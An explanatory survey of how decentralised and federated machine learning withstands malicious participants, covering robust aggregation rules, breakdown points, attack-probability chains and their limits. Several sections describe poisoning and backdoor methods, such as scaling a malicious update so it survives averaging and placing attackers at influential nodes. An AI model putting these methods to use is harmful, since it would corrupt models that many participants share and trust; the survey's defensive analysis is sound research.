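# Measuring how well decentralised machine learning withstands malicious participants

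## How decentralised training works and what a malicious participant can do

In decentralised machine learning, many participants train one model together, and no trusted party sees everything that goes into it. The participants may be phones, hospitals, companies or volunteers with spare graphics processors. Each does part of the computation on its own machine and passes on the result, a long list of numbers, which goes into the shared model. Nobody else can easily check how a participant arrived at its numbers, and a participant that sends false ones can ruin the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. Since about 2017, researchers have studied how many such participants a system can withstand and how to measure the harm they do.

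The best-known form of decentralised training is federated learning. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for a scheme in which phones keep their users' photos and messages and send a central server only changes to the model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives typical sizes. A phone system draws on a million to ten billion devices, the server picks 50 to 5,000 for each round, and any one phone will probably take part only once. Groups of institutions, such as hospitals or financial firms, have perhaps 2 to 100 members, most of which take part in every round. Peer networks have no central server. Some large language models are trained over the internet in open runs, which strangers can join with their own hardware.

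Some authors use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably and others swap their meanings, as Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) note in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*. Below, "client" means a participant in a system with a server, and "peer-to-peer learning" means that participants exchange updates directly.

### One round with a server

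A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model's outputs are on some data, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest. Training takes many small steps the opposite way. Federated averaging, the method of McMahan and colleagues, spreads those steps over many clients. A round goes like this:

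1. The server picks a random set of clients and sends them the current parameters.
2. Each client k takes several gradient steps on its own mₖ examples and arrives at its own version of the parameters, wₖ(t+1).
3. The clients send these versions back, and the server averages them, with more weight for clients that have more data:

w(t+1) = Σₖ (mₖ / m) · wₖ(t+1)

Here m is the number of examples that the selected clients hold between them. Take a model with a single parameter, now at 2.0, and three clients with 100, 100 and 200 examples. If they return 1.8, 2.2 and 1.5, the new value is (100 × 1.8 + 100 × 2.2 + 200 × 1.5) / 400 = 1.75, and the next round starts from there. Real models have millions or billions of parameters, and the server does the same sum for each one. (Clients can also send a gradient, or the change they made, instead of the parameters themselves. "Update" covers all of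 these.)

The server never receives the examples. This helps privacy, but it also means the server cannot check whether the third client really has 200 examples or trained on anything at all.

### One round between peers

Without a server, each participant keeps its own copy of the model and repeatedly mixes it with the copies of a few others. It helps to picture a graph in which the nodes are participants and a line joins any two that exchange messages. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, analysed a standard method of this kind. In each round node i computes a gradient on its own data, fetches its neighbours' parameters, takes a weighted average of their copies and its own, and then makes its gradient step from that average:

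xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ(t) − γ · gᵢ(t)

In this formula, xᵢ is node i's copy, gᵢ is the gradient at its old copy and γ is the step size. The weight Wᵢⱼ determines how much node j can affect node i. It is zero where no line joins the two nodes, and each node's weights add up to 1.

For example, four nodes, A, B, C and D, form a ring in which each has two neighbours, and all the averaging weights are one third. Their copies of a single parameter start at 1, 2, 3 and 6. A averages its own value with those of B and D and gets 3. In the same way, B gets 2, C about 3.67 and D about 3.33. The overall average is still 3, but the gap between the highest and lowest values has shrunk from 5 to 1.67. If A's gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.1, A then subtracts 0.2 and finishes the round at 2.8. Over many rounds the copies get closer together, although no machine holds an official version of the model.

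Lian and colleagues wanted to make training faster. A server has to communicate with all n participants, while a node in a ring communicates with only two, and on slow networks their method ran up to ten times faster than the version with a server. Removing the server also removes a single point of failure. But Hallaji, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decentralized Federated Learning* that participants must then vet one another and combine updates themselves.

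Now suppose that D is malicious and sends 100 in every round, whatever it receives. For simplicity, this example omits the gradient steps. After one round, A is at 34.3 and C is at 35. B is not connected to D, so it is still at 2, but it reaches 23.8 a round later, and every copy converges to 100. Yang and colleagues call this a "lazy" strategy because the attacker doesn't need to know anything. If a second malicious node keeps sending a different fixed value, the honest nodes never agree. The method also fails when the gradient steps are included.

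### Why averages fail, and three rules that limit outliers

Averaging updates on a server has the same weakness. For example, four honest clients might send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for one parameter, while a malicious client sends 100. The mean is 20.8, but the median, the middle value after sorting, is 1.0.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, a single malicious participant who knows the other updates can set the result to any value. The four honest values above add up to 4.0, so their mean is 1.0. Adding a fifth value of −9 changes the mean to −1.0, which moves the model by the same amount in the opposite direction.

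An aggregation rule combines the received updates into one, and a robust rule limits the effect of outlying updates. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that work on each parameter separately, the median and the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean drops the b largest and the b smallest values and averages the rest, where b is the number of malicious participants the designer wants to allow for. With b = 1, the trimmed mean drops 100 and 0.9 and averages the remaining values to get 1.03.

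Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. It scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − b − 2 updates nearest to it, then adopts the update with the lowest score. With five participants and b = 1, each score uses the two nearest updates. In the example, each 1.0 scores 0.01, the 1.1 and the 0.9 each score 0.02, and the 100 scores nearly 20,000, so Krum picks a 1.0.

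The score counts only the distances to near neighbours because two attackers could exploit a score that counted the distances to all the other updates. One would send an enormous update, dragging the centre of all the updates far away, and the other would send that centre as its own update and have it chosen.

In a peer network, each honest node can apply such a rule to the messages from its neighbours. The guarantees hold only while b stays below some share of the participants, and even then an attacker keeps some influence. In the example, the malicious client can still put the trimmed mean anywhere between 0.97 and 1.03. This range is narrow, but the client can push in the same direction in every round and on every parameter. Yin and colleagues warn that even a few machines can significantly reduce performance by sending false values of moderate size, which are hard to detect.

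### Byzantine participants, poisoning and backdoors

The least restricted attacker in this literature is the Byzantine participant. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which generals around a city must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, while traitors among them send false messages, even contradictory ones to different generals. Computer scientists now use it for any machine in a network that may deviate from the protocol in any way. Blanchard and colleagues note that stalled processes and skewed data samples can also cause such deviations, but their proof assumes the worst case, in which Byzantine participants know the aggregation rule, see the other updates and work together.

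Poisoning is narrower than Byzantine behaviour. In data poisoning, the attacker changes training examples, for instance by swapping their labels, and then follows the training procedure as prescribed. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the false update directly. Data poisoning works by producing a bad update, so an attacker who can send any update can imitate any data poisoner. A Byzantine participant can do all of this, and can also send nothing or send each neighbour something different. Avent and colleagues observe that defences against Byzantine updates can therefore also serve against data poisoning. But a defence that works against data poisoning, such as swapped labels, may fail against an attacker who edits updates.

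Model poisoning seems to be much stronger than data poisoning. According to *XFED* (2026), which introduces a model poisoning attack, data poisoning has proved only minimally effective at lowering the joint model's accuracy. But data poisoning demands less of the attacker, who may control what a device records without controlling the software that computes the update. Usage of the terms also varies, so it helps to check what the attacker in a given experiment could change. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, counts it as data poisoning when clients alter their model's parameters.

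An attacker can use either data poisoning or model poisoning to mount an untargeted attack or to plant a backdoor. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy or keeps training from converging. A backdoor leaves overall accuracy intact and adds a behaviour that appears only on inputs containing a trigger the attacker chooses. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an image classifier labels green cars as birds whenever the picture contains a small added mark. The trigger can also be a natural feature, such as the car's green colour, in which case the model labels every green car as a bird. Defences against untargeted attacks often miss backdoors because a backdoored model does well on ordinary test data and the poisoned updates can look much like honest ones.

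Planting one can take a single round. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes an attack called model replacement, which multiplies the malicious update so that it survives the averaging. Suppose ten clients count equally and training is nearly finished, so that the honest ones barely change the model. An attacker who wants to move a parameter by 0.3 sends a change of 3.0, the server divides by ten, and the attacker's model becomes everyone's model. (A median would have thrown the 3.0 out.)

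### How researchers describe an attacker

Saying that a defence works means little without describing the attacker. The five most important properties are how many attackers there are, what they know, whether they coordinate, where they are in the network and when they act.

If b of the n participants are malicious, the malicious fraction is b/n. This fraction is negligible for one malicious phone among millions, but it is one fifth for one malicious hospital in a group of five.

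Attackers differ in how much they know. In federated learning, every client receives the current model to train, so even a weak attacker usually sees the parameters, though sometimes only an old copy. *XFED* distinguishes attackers with partial knowledge, who see only what the clients under their control see, from attackers with full knowledge. The most knowledgeable attacker, called omniscient, knows every honest update and the defence in use. In the example above, the attacker needed the sum of the honest updates to calculate the value of −9. An attacker without that sum would have to estimate it from its own data.

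Attackers can coordinate by sending matching updates in the same round, or by passing on what they learned in an early round to attackers in a later one. Apparently separate attackers may be one person running many identities, known as Sybil identities.

An attacker's position in the network matters little when every client communicates only with the server, unless the attacker controls the server, a case that Avent and colleagues set aside. Position matters much more in a peer network. An attacker with many neighbours can reach many copies of the model directly, and attackers who make up most of an honest node's neighbours supply most of what that node receives.

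*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) contrasts attackers who send backdoored updates over many rounds with attackers who replace the model once, near the end of training. A lone attacker's backdoor may fade as later rounds overwrite it. Late replacement can be highly effective, but the same paper describes it as less realistic. An attacker's options also depend on the kind of system. A phone that takes part once has one chance to attack, whereas a hospital that takes part in every round can watch how the model responds and adjust its attack.

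### When honest participants disagree

The robust rules above depend on honest updates lying close together, and often they do not. Take two hospitals that train a model to tell benign breast tumours from malignant ones. One runs a screening programme and sees mostly benign cases. The other takes referrals, most of them malignant. From the same starting parameters, the screening hospital's data push the model towards answering "benign" and the referral hospital's data push it towards "malignant". Both hospitals are honest, and their updates point in different directions. Heterogeneity is the degree to which honest participants' data, and so their updates, differ. (Many papers call such data "non-IID", for "not independent and identically distributed".)

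*Federated learning with differential privacy for breast cancer diagnosis* used such a split to imitate real hospitals, giving some clients mostly benign cases and others mostly malignant ones. *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence for brain tumor MRI* lists other sources of difference in brain scan data, including scanner makes and field strengths, imaging protocols, patient demographics and annotation habits. *Towards generalizable Federated Learning in medical imaging*, a case study on mammograms, warns that variations that might not trouble a radiologist can greatly affect a model's accuracy.

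Robust rules can make this worse. Suppose the referral hospital sends an honest update of −3 and four screening hospitals send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. The plain mean is 0.2. The median is 1.0, the trimmed mean is 0.97 and Krum picks a 1.0, so all three rules largely discard the update from the one hospital that has many malignant cases. The rules cannot tell from these numbers alone that the update is honest, because an attacker could also have sent −3. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) found that on heterogeneous data the robust rules then in use could fail to converge even without any Byzantine participants.

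## What "immune" and "attack probability" mean

A rule can resist every attacker and still be useless. Yin and colleagues give the extreme example of a server that outputs zero whatever the participants send. No Byzantine participant can influence it, but it learns nothing. Resistance therefore needs to be measured alongside usefulness.

In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, plain averaging reached 88.0% accuracy without attackers. When 5% of the machines trained on swapped labels, averaging fell to 76.8%, while the median reached 87.2%. A model that always answers zero would be right about 10% of the time, with or without attackers. Because its accuracy would not fall, a ranking by lost accuracy alone would put it ahead of the median.

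Yin and colleagues also worked out how accurate a method can be while resisting attackers. Suppose n machines hold k examples each and b of the machines are malicious. For losses shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

(1/√k) × (b/n + 1/√n)

The term b/n comes from the attackers and 1/√n from ordinary sampling noise. With 100 machines, 10 of them malicious, both terms equal 0.1. Adding machines reduces the noise, but the attackers' term stays the same if they remain a tenth of the total. Attackers always keep some influence over a method that learns from its participants, so no such method is literally "immune", and it is more useful to ask how much influence they have.

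### What a complete claim contains

A claim of robustness has to specify which attackers it allows, what counts as harm, the bound on that harm and the probability that the bound holds. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) specifies all four for a peer-to-peer method in which each honest node fetches models from s random peers every round. Fewer than half of the nodes may be malicious, and one omniscient attacker controls them and can send each honest node something different. Harm is measured by the gradient of the honest nodes' average loss. This gradient is close to zero when small steps can no longer improve the model much. With probability at least p over the random choice of peers, each honest node must end with a model at which the squared length of the gradient is at most ε on average.

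The always-zero rule generally fails this test because the gradient at zero is usually large. A backdoored model can pass it, since the trigger may never occur in honest data. The size of ε also matters. One part shrinks during training. Another part grows with heterogeneity and with the share of attackers a node may draw, and further training does not remove it.

Leaving out how the attackers are chosen can hide a large difference in the damage they do. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) examined an older defence called DETOX, in which the server gives several workers the same computation and takes a majority vote. With 15 workers in groups of three, two attackers in the same group outvote its honest member and corrupt a fifth of the gradients. If the attackers are placed at random, they share a group only one time in seven, so on average they corrupt about 3%. DETOX's guarantee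 relied on this random placement, but an attacker who can choose which workers to take over can corrupt 20% every time. ByzShield splits the work so that any two workers share at most one of 25 tasks, which limits two attackers to corrupting 4% of the gradients.

Even within one paper, "robust to b attackers" could refer to very different kinds of attacker. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) considers both omniscient attackers who can change from round to round and randomly chosen attackers who collude little and change only every few rounds.

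### Six probabilities with one name

"Attack probability" can mean any of the following:

1. **A given participant is malicious.** Researchers assume this number. To prove the limit above, Yin and colleagues let each machine be malicious with the same probability, independently of the others, because this makes the analysis easier.
2. **Attackers enter a sample, or outnumber the honest participants in it.** This follows from the protocol once someone has assumed b, provided the selection really is random. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10, at least one attacker is present 67% of the time, but attackers form a majority only about 0.003% of the time.
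3. **A malicious participant attacks in a given round.** Experimenters usually set this themselves. In *STAR-FL* (2026), which proposes a way to detect attackers, malicious clients poison their data every third round. Rahnama and Antsaklis (2017), in *Resilient Learning-Based Control for Synchronization of Passive Multi-Agent Systems under Attack*, who study the control of networked machines, use the words "attack probability" in exactly this sense.
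4. **An attack goes undetected.** Experiments measure this for a particular detector and a particular attack.
5. **An attack succeeds once someone makes it.** Experiments measure this as well, usually through the attack success rate.
6. **Anyone attacks a real system at all.** Neither a protocol nor a simulation can supply this number, and there seems to be no measurement of it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that attackers will control only a small share of clients because breaking into many devices is expensive. That is a reason to expect few malicious clients, but it doesn't give the probability of an attack.

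An attack success rate of 60% means that the model does what the attacker wants on 60% of the test inputs, not that 60% of attacks work. To estimate the probability that an attack works, a researcher would have to decide what counts as success (say, a rate above 50%), repeat the whole training run many times and count the successful runs. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, run each setting five times, which is enough to compare averages when the differences are large but too few to estimate a probability precisely. Even if none of the five runs succeeded, the true probability could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

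### From an attack to harm

These probabilities fit together as a chain. In a single round, harm requires that someone attacks the system (A), that at least one of their participants enters the sample (S), that it sends a false update (F), that no detector removes the update (U), and that the update does more harm than the chosen bound allows (H). The probability of all five is

P(harm) = P(A) × P(S | A) × P(F | A, S) × P(U | A, S, F) × P(H | A, S, F, U)

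The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is a probability among the cases in which all the earlier events have happened. The chance that a given participant is malicious affects how many participants the attacker controls, which in turn affects the factors, most directly P(S | A), so it has no factor of its own.

This example uses the 67% from the list and invented values for the other factors. Someone attacks with probability 10%, a malicious client attacks one time in three, the detector misses 20% of false updates, and half of the missed updates do harm. The product is 0.22%. If the attacker studies the detector, so that it misses 90% of false updates, and attacks at every opportunity, the product rises to 3.0%, more than thirteen times as much, with the same protocol and defence.

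Most security experiments start with attackers already in place, which amounts to setting P(A) to 1. Their results show the harm to expect if someone attacks, but estimating the risk to a deployed system also requires a value for P(A).

### Why separate estimates do not multiply

The chain is exact only if every factor refers to the same attacker. Multiplying a selection probability from one paper, a detection rate from another and a success rate from a third treats the events as independent, but a competent attacker works to make them coincide.

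Timing is the simplest case. Chen and colleagues consider a server that draws 10% of the clients each round and put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, which they call almost impossible. That is the chance that the server draws one particular client in five particular rounds. An attacker with 10 of 100 clients needs only one of them in each round, and the chance of that is 0.67⁵, about 13%. Nor does the attacker have to name the five rounds in advance. Waiting for such a streak takes about 19 rounds on average. (Chen and colleagues are still right that an experiment exaggerates the threat if it simply places a fixed number of attackers in every round.)

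Attackers can also make their own selection more likely. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the expected malicious share among those present as

b·r / (b·r + (n − b)·h)

where r is the chance that a malicious participant is online and h the chance that an honest one is. If 10% of participants are malicious and always online, while honest ones are online a tenth of the time, the attackers make up 53% of those present. Some servers choose clients by a score that the clients report themselves. *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies* (2025) proposes such a scheme and concedes that malicious clients could lie about their score and take part more often.

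The timing of an attack within the run also matters. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) found that poisoning in late rounds works best when many malicious clients are available, and that the model can recover within a few rounds once their number drops. An average over the whole run would not reveal that an attack was confined to the final rounds.

In a peer network, the attacker may also choose which nodes to compromise. Gabrielli and Tolomei placed 5 malicious nodes among 50 in a network with a small, well-connected core. Their backdoor's average success rate was 17.0% when the malicious nodes were placed at random and 60.6% when their positions were chosen for influence. Multiplying the 17.0% rate by the probability of an attack would badly understate the risk from an attacker who can choose positions.

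The choice of target has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher tries ten backdoors and one of them works. The average success rate is 10%, but participants receive the model, so an attacker can test all ten privately and use the one that works.

Taking the worst value of every factor can overstate the risk, because there may be no single attack that achieves them all. Rahnama and Antsaklis note that larger falsifications do more damage but are harder to hide. A sounder method is to calculate the whole chain for one complete attack strategy, repeat this for other strategies and report the worst result, although this covers only the strategies the evaluator has thought of.

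### How risk accumulates over rounds

Training takes many rounds, and a small risk in each adds up. If a bad round has probability q and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one bad round in T is

1 − (1 − q)ᵀ

With q = 0.1%, this is about 10% after 100 rounds, 63% after 1,000 and over 99% after 5,000. To keep the total at 1% over 1,000 rounds, q has to be about 0.001%.

Peer networks need an even smaller q, because every honest node draws its own sample in every round. With 80 honest nodes and 1,000 rounds there are 80,000 draws, so keeping the total risk to 1% requires a q of roughly one in eight million. The probability p of El Mrini and colleagues covers all these draws, which makes it much more informative than a figure for one node in one round.

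Real rounds may not be independent. Maric and Abbas point out that in satellite networks, orbits, weather and schedules can make the participants in one round depend on those in earlier rounds. If a server draws one group and keeps it for all 1,000 rounds, the chance of ever having a bad round is only 0.1%, but if any round is bad, they all are. Attackers can also create dependence. Kairouz and colleagues observe in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that one attacker with many colluding clients could take part continuously and change the attack as training progresses.

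A model can also survive bad rounds. Maric and Abbas simulated 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, with a server that used the median. When each client took part only 3% of the time, attackers exceeded the assumed limit of one third in about a fifth of the rounds. Training still didn't collapse, but the error levelled off near 0.01, whereas it fell below 0.001 when clients took part 30% of the time. Some of that gap may come from having fewer honest updates to combine. For a backdoor that needs only one successful round, though, the chance of at least one bad round is much closer to the chance of harm.

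### Worst-case and high-probability guarantees

A worst-case guarantee holds whatever the attackers send, as long as there are no more of them than the method allows for. In the earlier five-client example, the trimmed mean guarantees that the malicious client can't move the result outside the range from 0.97 to 1.03. But if a second client turns malicious, the two together can push the result as far as they like. The guarantee doesn't involve probability, so it can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

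Under a high-probability guarantee, the bound has a small chance of failing, and the guarantee's strength depends on where the randomness comes from. For Yin and colleagues, it comes from which examples the honest machines hold, so the guarantee applies even to attackers who know everything and collude. For El Mrini and colleagues, it comes from the honest nodes' choice of peers. Their nodes fetch models instead of waiting for others to send them, because otherwise the attackers could reach every honest node in every round. In DETOX, the randomness comes from which machines are malicious, which an attacker may be able to choose.

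Designers accept some chance of failure because ruling it out would require too much communication. In a network of 10,000 nodes with 1,000 attackers, a node would have to contact at least 2,000 peers per round to guarantee an honest majority in every possible sample. El Mrini and colleagues prove that, for a fixed malicious fraction, the number of peers need only grow with the logarithm of the network's size if a small failure probability is acceptable. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) likewise derives a sufficient sample size for training with a server.

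Neither kind of guarantee limits the damage once its conditions fail. If p is 99%, up to one training run in a hundred may include a sample with more attackers than the aggregation rule can handle, and the proof gives no bound on the damage to that run.

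## The share of malicious participants a method can tolerate

Nearly every guarantee assumes a limit on the fraction of participants who are malicious. The breakdown point is the fraction at or beyond which a method can guarantee nothing. The plain mean's breakdown point is practically zero because a single attacker can control it. The trimmed mean withstands only the number of attackers, b, that it is set up for. The median withstands any minority, so controlling it among five participants takes three attackers. No rule can do better, because every method fails when half the participants are malicious.

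### Why no method survives at one half

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, prove that no method can guarantee an approximately correct answer when half the participants are malicious. Suppose there are two participants, one of them malicious, and a server must find a parameter value within 1 of the value that best fits the honest participant's data. The honest participant's data favour 0, and the malicious one behaves exactly like an honest participant whose data favour 10. The server can't tell which of them is honest, so its answer would have to be within 1 of both 0 and 10, which is impossible. Allowing a larger error doesn't help, because the attacker can claim 10,000 instead of 10. The same argument applies to two groups of 50.

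It has four premises:

1. The server doesn't know who is malicious.
2. A malicious participant can imitate an honest one that has different data.
3. The server has nothing to go on except the participants' messages.
4. The same messages always lead to the same answer.

Letting the server choose at random helps little. Its answer can't be close to both 0 and 10, so in one of the two cases it fails at least half the time. Trusted data would help more, since the server could check which value fits the data, but many systems rely on participants because the server has no such data. Giving all honest participants identical data wouldn't help either, because the server would still receive 0 from 50 participants and 10 from another 50.

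When fewer than half the participants are malicious, identical data help, because the larger group must be the honest one. More generally, the accuracy a server can guarantee depends on how much the honest participants' data overlap. If the model that best suits any n − b participants stays the same when up to b of them are removed, the server can recover it exactly. Liu and colleagues show that if the best model can shift by up to ε, no deterministic method can guarantee an error below ε, and they construct one that achieves 2ε. Their construction is of theoretical use only, because it has to examine every group of n − b participants, about 17 trillion groups when 10 of 100 are malicious. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) gives an algorithm that recovers the exact answer without a server, if every peer can reach every other, the same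 overlap condition holds and the ratio of malicious to honest peers is small enough.

### Why some peer networks have a limit of one third

Without a server, attackers can also exploit slow messages. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, by El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), proves that when a message may take any length of time, no method works once a third of the nodes are malicious.

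An example with three nodes shows why. A holds the value 0, B holds 10, C is malicious, and messages between A and B are slow. C tells A that it holds 0 and tells B that it holds 10. A can't wait for B, because B might be malicious and never answer. In that case the honest nodes would be A and C, which both report 0, so A has to settle on 0. B has to settle on 10 for the same reason, so the two honest nodes never agree.

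Counting messages gives the same limit. A node can wait for only n − b messages, and b of those may come from attackers. The remaining n − 2b outnumber the attackers' messages only if n is greater than 3b.

If every message has a deadline, an attacker that stays silent can be detected, and a method can tolerate a larger share of attackers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues state that their trimmed-mean method then needs only an honest majority. The method of El Mrini and colleagues, which has a limit of one half, also relies on a common clock.

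But the one-third limit can apply even with a clock, if the peers must agree exactly on what each participant sent. Liu and colleagues note that peers can imitate a trusted server when fewer than a third of them are malicious. The peers use Byzantine broadcast, in which nodes relay what they have heard until all honest nodes hold the same list of messages. With three nodes, relaying may fail. If C sends B a 10 but A tells B that C sent 0, B cannot tell whether A or C is lying.

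A method that tolerates more attackers may be slower or less accurate. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare their trimmed mean with minimum-diameter averaging. In minimum-diameter averaging, a node leaves out b of the updates it received, chosen so that the remaining updates lie as close together as possible, and averages the rest.

| Setting | Condition | Most attackers among 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
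| Trusted server, any method | n ≥ 2b + 1 | 49 |
| Peers with deadlines, trimmed mean | n ≥ 2b + 1 | 49 |
| Peers with deadlines, minimum-diameter averaging | n ≥ 4b + 1 | 24 |
| Peers with unlimited delays, trimmed mean | n ≥ 3b + 1 | 33 |
| Peers with unlimited delays, minimum-diameter averaging | n ≥ 6b + 1 | 16 |

With unlimited delays, the trimmed mean tolerates about twice as many attackers, but it needs many more messages. In their tests it slowed training more than tenfold, against at most 1.7 times for minimum-diameter averaging when the nodes had similar data. Its guaranteed accuracy is also worse, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of honest nodes. (All these limits assume that every node can reach every other. In sparser networks, the limit also depends on who is connected to whom.)

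### How far the aggregate can stray from the honest average

A breakdown point says when protection ends, but not how good it is before then. For that, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a measure that later papers call (n, b, κ)-robustness. An aggregation rule R has this property if, for any updates v₁ to vₙ and any group S of n − b participants,

‖R(v₁, …, vₙ) − v̄_S‖² ≤ κ × (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖vᵢ − v̄_S‖²

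Here v̄_S is the average update of the group. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and that average, and the right side is κ times the group's variance. The inequality has to hold for every group of n − b participants because any of these groups might be the honest one. A smaller κ means a more robust rule, and no finite κ satisfies the inequality for the plain mean.

Suppose two of seven participants are malicious. The five honest ones send 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, which have a mean of 4 and a variance of 24. If both attackers send 0, the median of all seven values is 0. Its squared error relative to the honest mean is 16, so κ must be at least 16/24, or 2/3.

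No other rule can do better on this input. Five of the seven participants sent 0, and they might be the honest ones. Their variance would then be zero, so the inequality would require an output of exactly 0. That output is off by 4 if the honest group instead includes the two tens. The same reasoning shows that κ cannot be below b/(n − 2b), which here is also 2/3.

The median does worse on other inputs. If the honest values are 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10, their mean is 6 and their variance is again 24. Two attackers who send 0 bring the median down to 0, which gives a squared error of 36 and a κ of at least 1.5. Krum also picks 0, while the trimmed mean gives 3.3, a squared error of about 7. The median and Krum have this weakness even in large systems. Suppose 500 honest participants send −1, another 500 send +1, and a single attacker sends +1. Both rules then output 1, although the honest mean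 is 0, so their κ is at least 1, compared with a lower limit of 1/999 for 1,001 participants and one attacker.

*Fixing by Mixing* offers a repair called nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying a rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − b updates nearest to it, including itself. In the example with three honest tens, each 0 becomes 2 and each 10 becomes 6. This moves the median from 0 to 2 and reduces the squared error from 36 to 16.

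Allouah and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 17 participants, 4 of them malicious, and very uneven data. They ran five attacks and recorded the best accuracy the model reached during training. Under the worst attack for each method, mixing raised accuracy from 10% to 70% for Krum and from 27% to 79% for the trimmed mean. Training without attackers reached 98%. In theory the trimmed mean should not have needed mixing, since its κ already shrinks in proportion to b/n. So κ limits the worst case but poorly predicts how two defences will compare in an experiment.

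### The error that more training cannot remove

Researchers use (b, ε)-resilience to assess the finished model rather than a single round. As El Mrini and colleagues define it, each honest node must end up with a model at which the squared length of the honest participants' average gradient is at most ε on average, despite b malicious participants. Some papers define ε differently. Liu and colleagues measure the distance to the best parameters, because multiplying every loss by ten makes the gradients ten times larger without changing which model is best. Values of ε from different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

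If the server uses a rule with robustness κ and runs T rounds of gradient descent, Allouah and colleagues prove that

ε ≤ 4κG² + 4L(F₀ − F*)/T

G² is an upper limit on the variance of the honest gradients, and so measures heterogeneity. L limits how quickly the gradients change with the parameters, and F₀ − F* is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Doubling the number of rounds halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged.

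The seven values from before show where this remaining error comes from if they are treated as gradients. Honest participants send 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and attackers send two more zeros. The median is 0, so the server does not update the model. But the average honest gradient is 4, so a better model exists. The attackers can keep the model unchanged by sending the same zeros in every later round.

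The best rules have a κ of order b/n, so the remaining error is of order (b/n) × G². No method of combining the updates can improve on that order. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, where each client takes several gradient steps per round, extra steps reduce the error from random noise in the gradients but not the error from heterogeneity.

A fixed limit G² is often unrealistic, though. Suppose one participant's loss is θ²/2 and another's is constant. Their gradients are θ and 0, and the variance, θ²/4, grows without limit as θ does. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the variance of the honest gradients be as large as

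G² + B² × ‖average honest gradient‖²

In the example, G is 0 and B² is 1. With this looser assumption, the breakdown point falls from 1/2 to

1/(2 + B²)

which is one third when B² is 1 and one quarter when B² is 2. Below that point, the error any method can guarantee is still at least

ε ≥ ¼ × b/(n − (2 + B²)b) × G²

With 100 participants and B² = 2, this comes to 0.04G² for 10 attackers, 0.25G² for 20 and 1.5G² for 24, and there is no bound for 25.

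The proof extends the argument for the one-half limit. One group of b participants favours one model, another group of b favours a distant one, and either group could be the malicious one. The other n − 2b participants are honest, but their losses are so flat that they barely differ between the two models. They keep the malicious fraction below one half but do little to help the server choose between the models. A larger B allows these participants to have flatter losses and the two models to be further apart. At the breakdown point, the distance between the models can be arbitrarily large.

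The same paper reports an experiment in which each of ten honest participants held images of only one handwritten digit, and between one and nine attackers sent reversed gradients. Four aggregation rules, each combined with nearest neighbour mixing, failed to converge once attackers made up more than a quarter of the participants. This supports the claim that heterogeneity lowers the limit, but it is weaker evidence for the exact formula. A quarter corresponds to B² = 2, but the paper's value of B is only a rule-of-thumb approximation, and another aggregation rule might have tolerated slightly more attackers.

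### What a bound on the average leaves out

All these quantities are averages over the honest participants' data, so a model can satisfy a tight bound and still fail badly on rare inputs. Suppose the average loss may exceed its lowest value by at most ε = 0.01. An attacker plants a backdoor that makes the model misclassify one kind of image, which makes up one in 10,000 honest examples. Raising the loss on those images by 5 pushes the probability the model gives the correct label below 1%, but raises the average loss by only 0.0005.

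The remaining error may also fall mostly on honest participants with unusual data, such as the referral hospital in the earlier example. El-Mhamdi and colleagues list this as a limitation of all Byzantine learning methods.

### Does robustness conflict with learning?

In *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue that the usual rules can't protect anyone who needs to learn from others. Their argument covers rules that measure an update's distance from a reference point and rules that test how the model behaves with the update.

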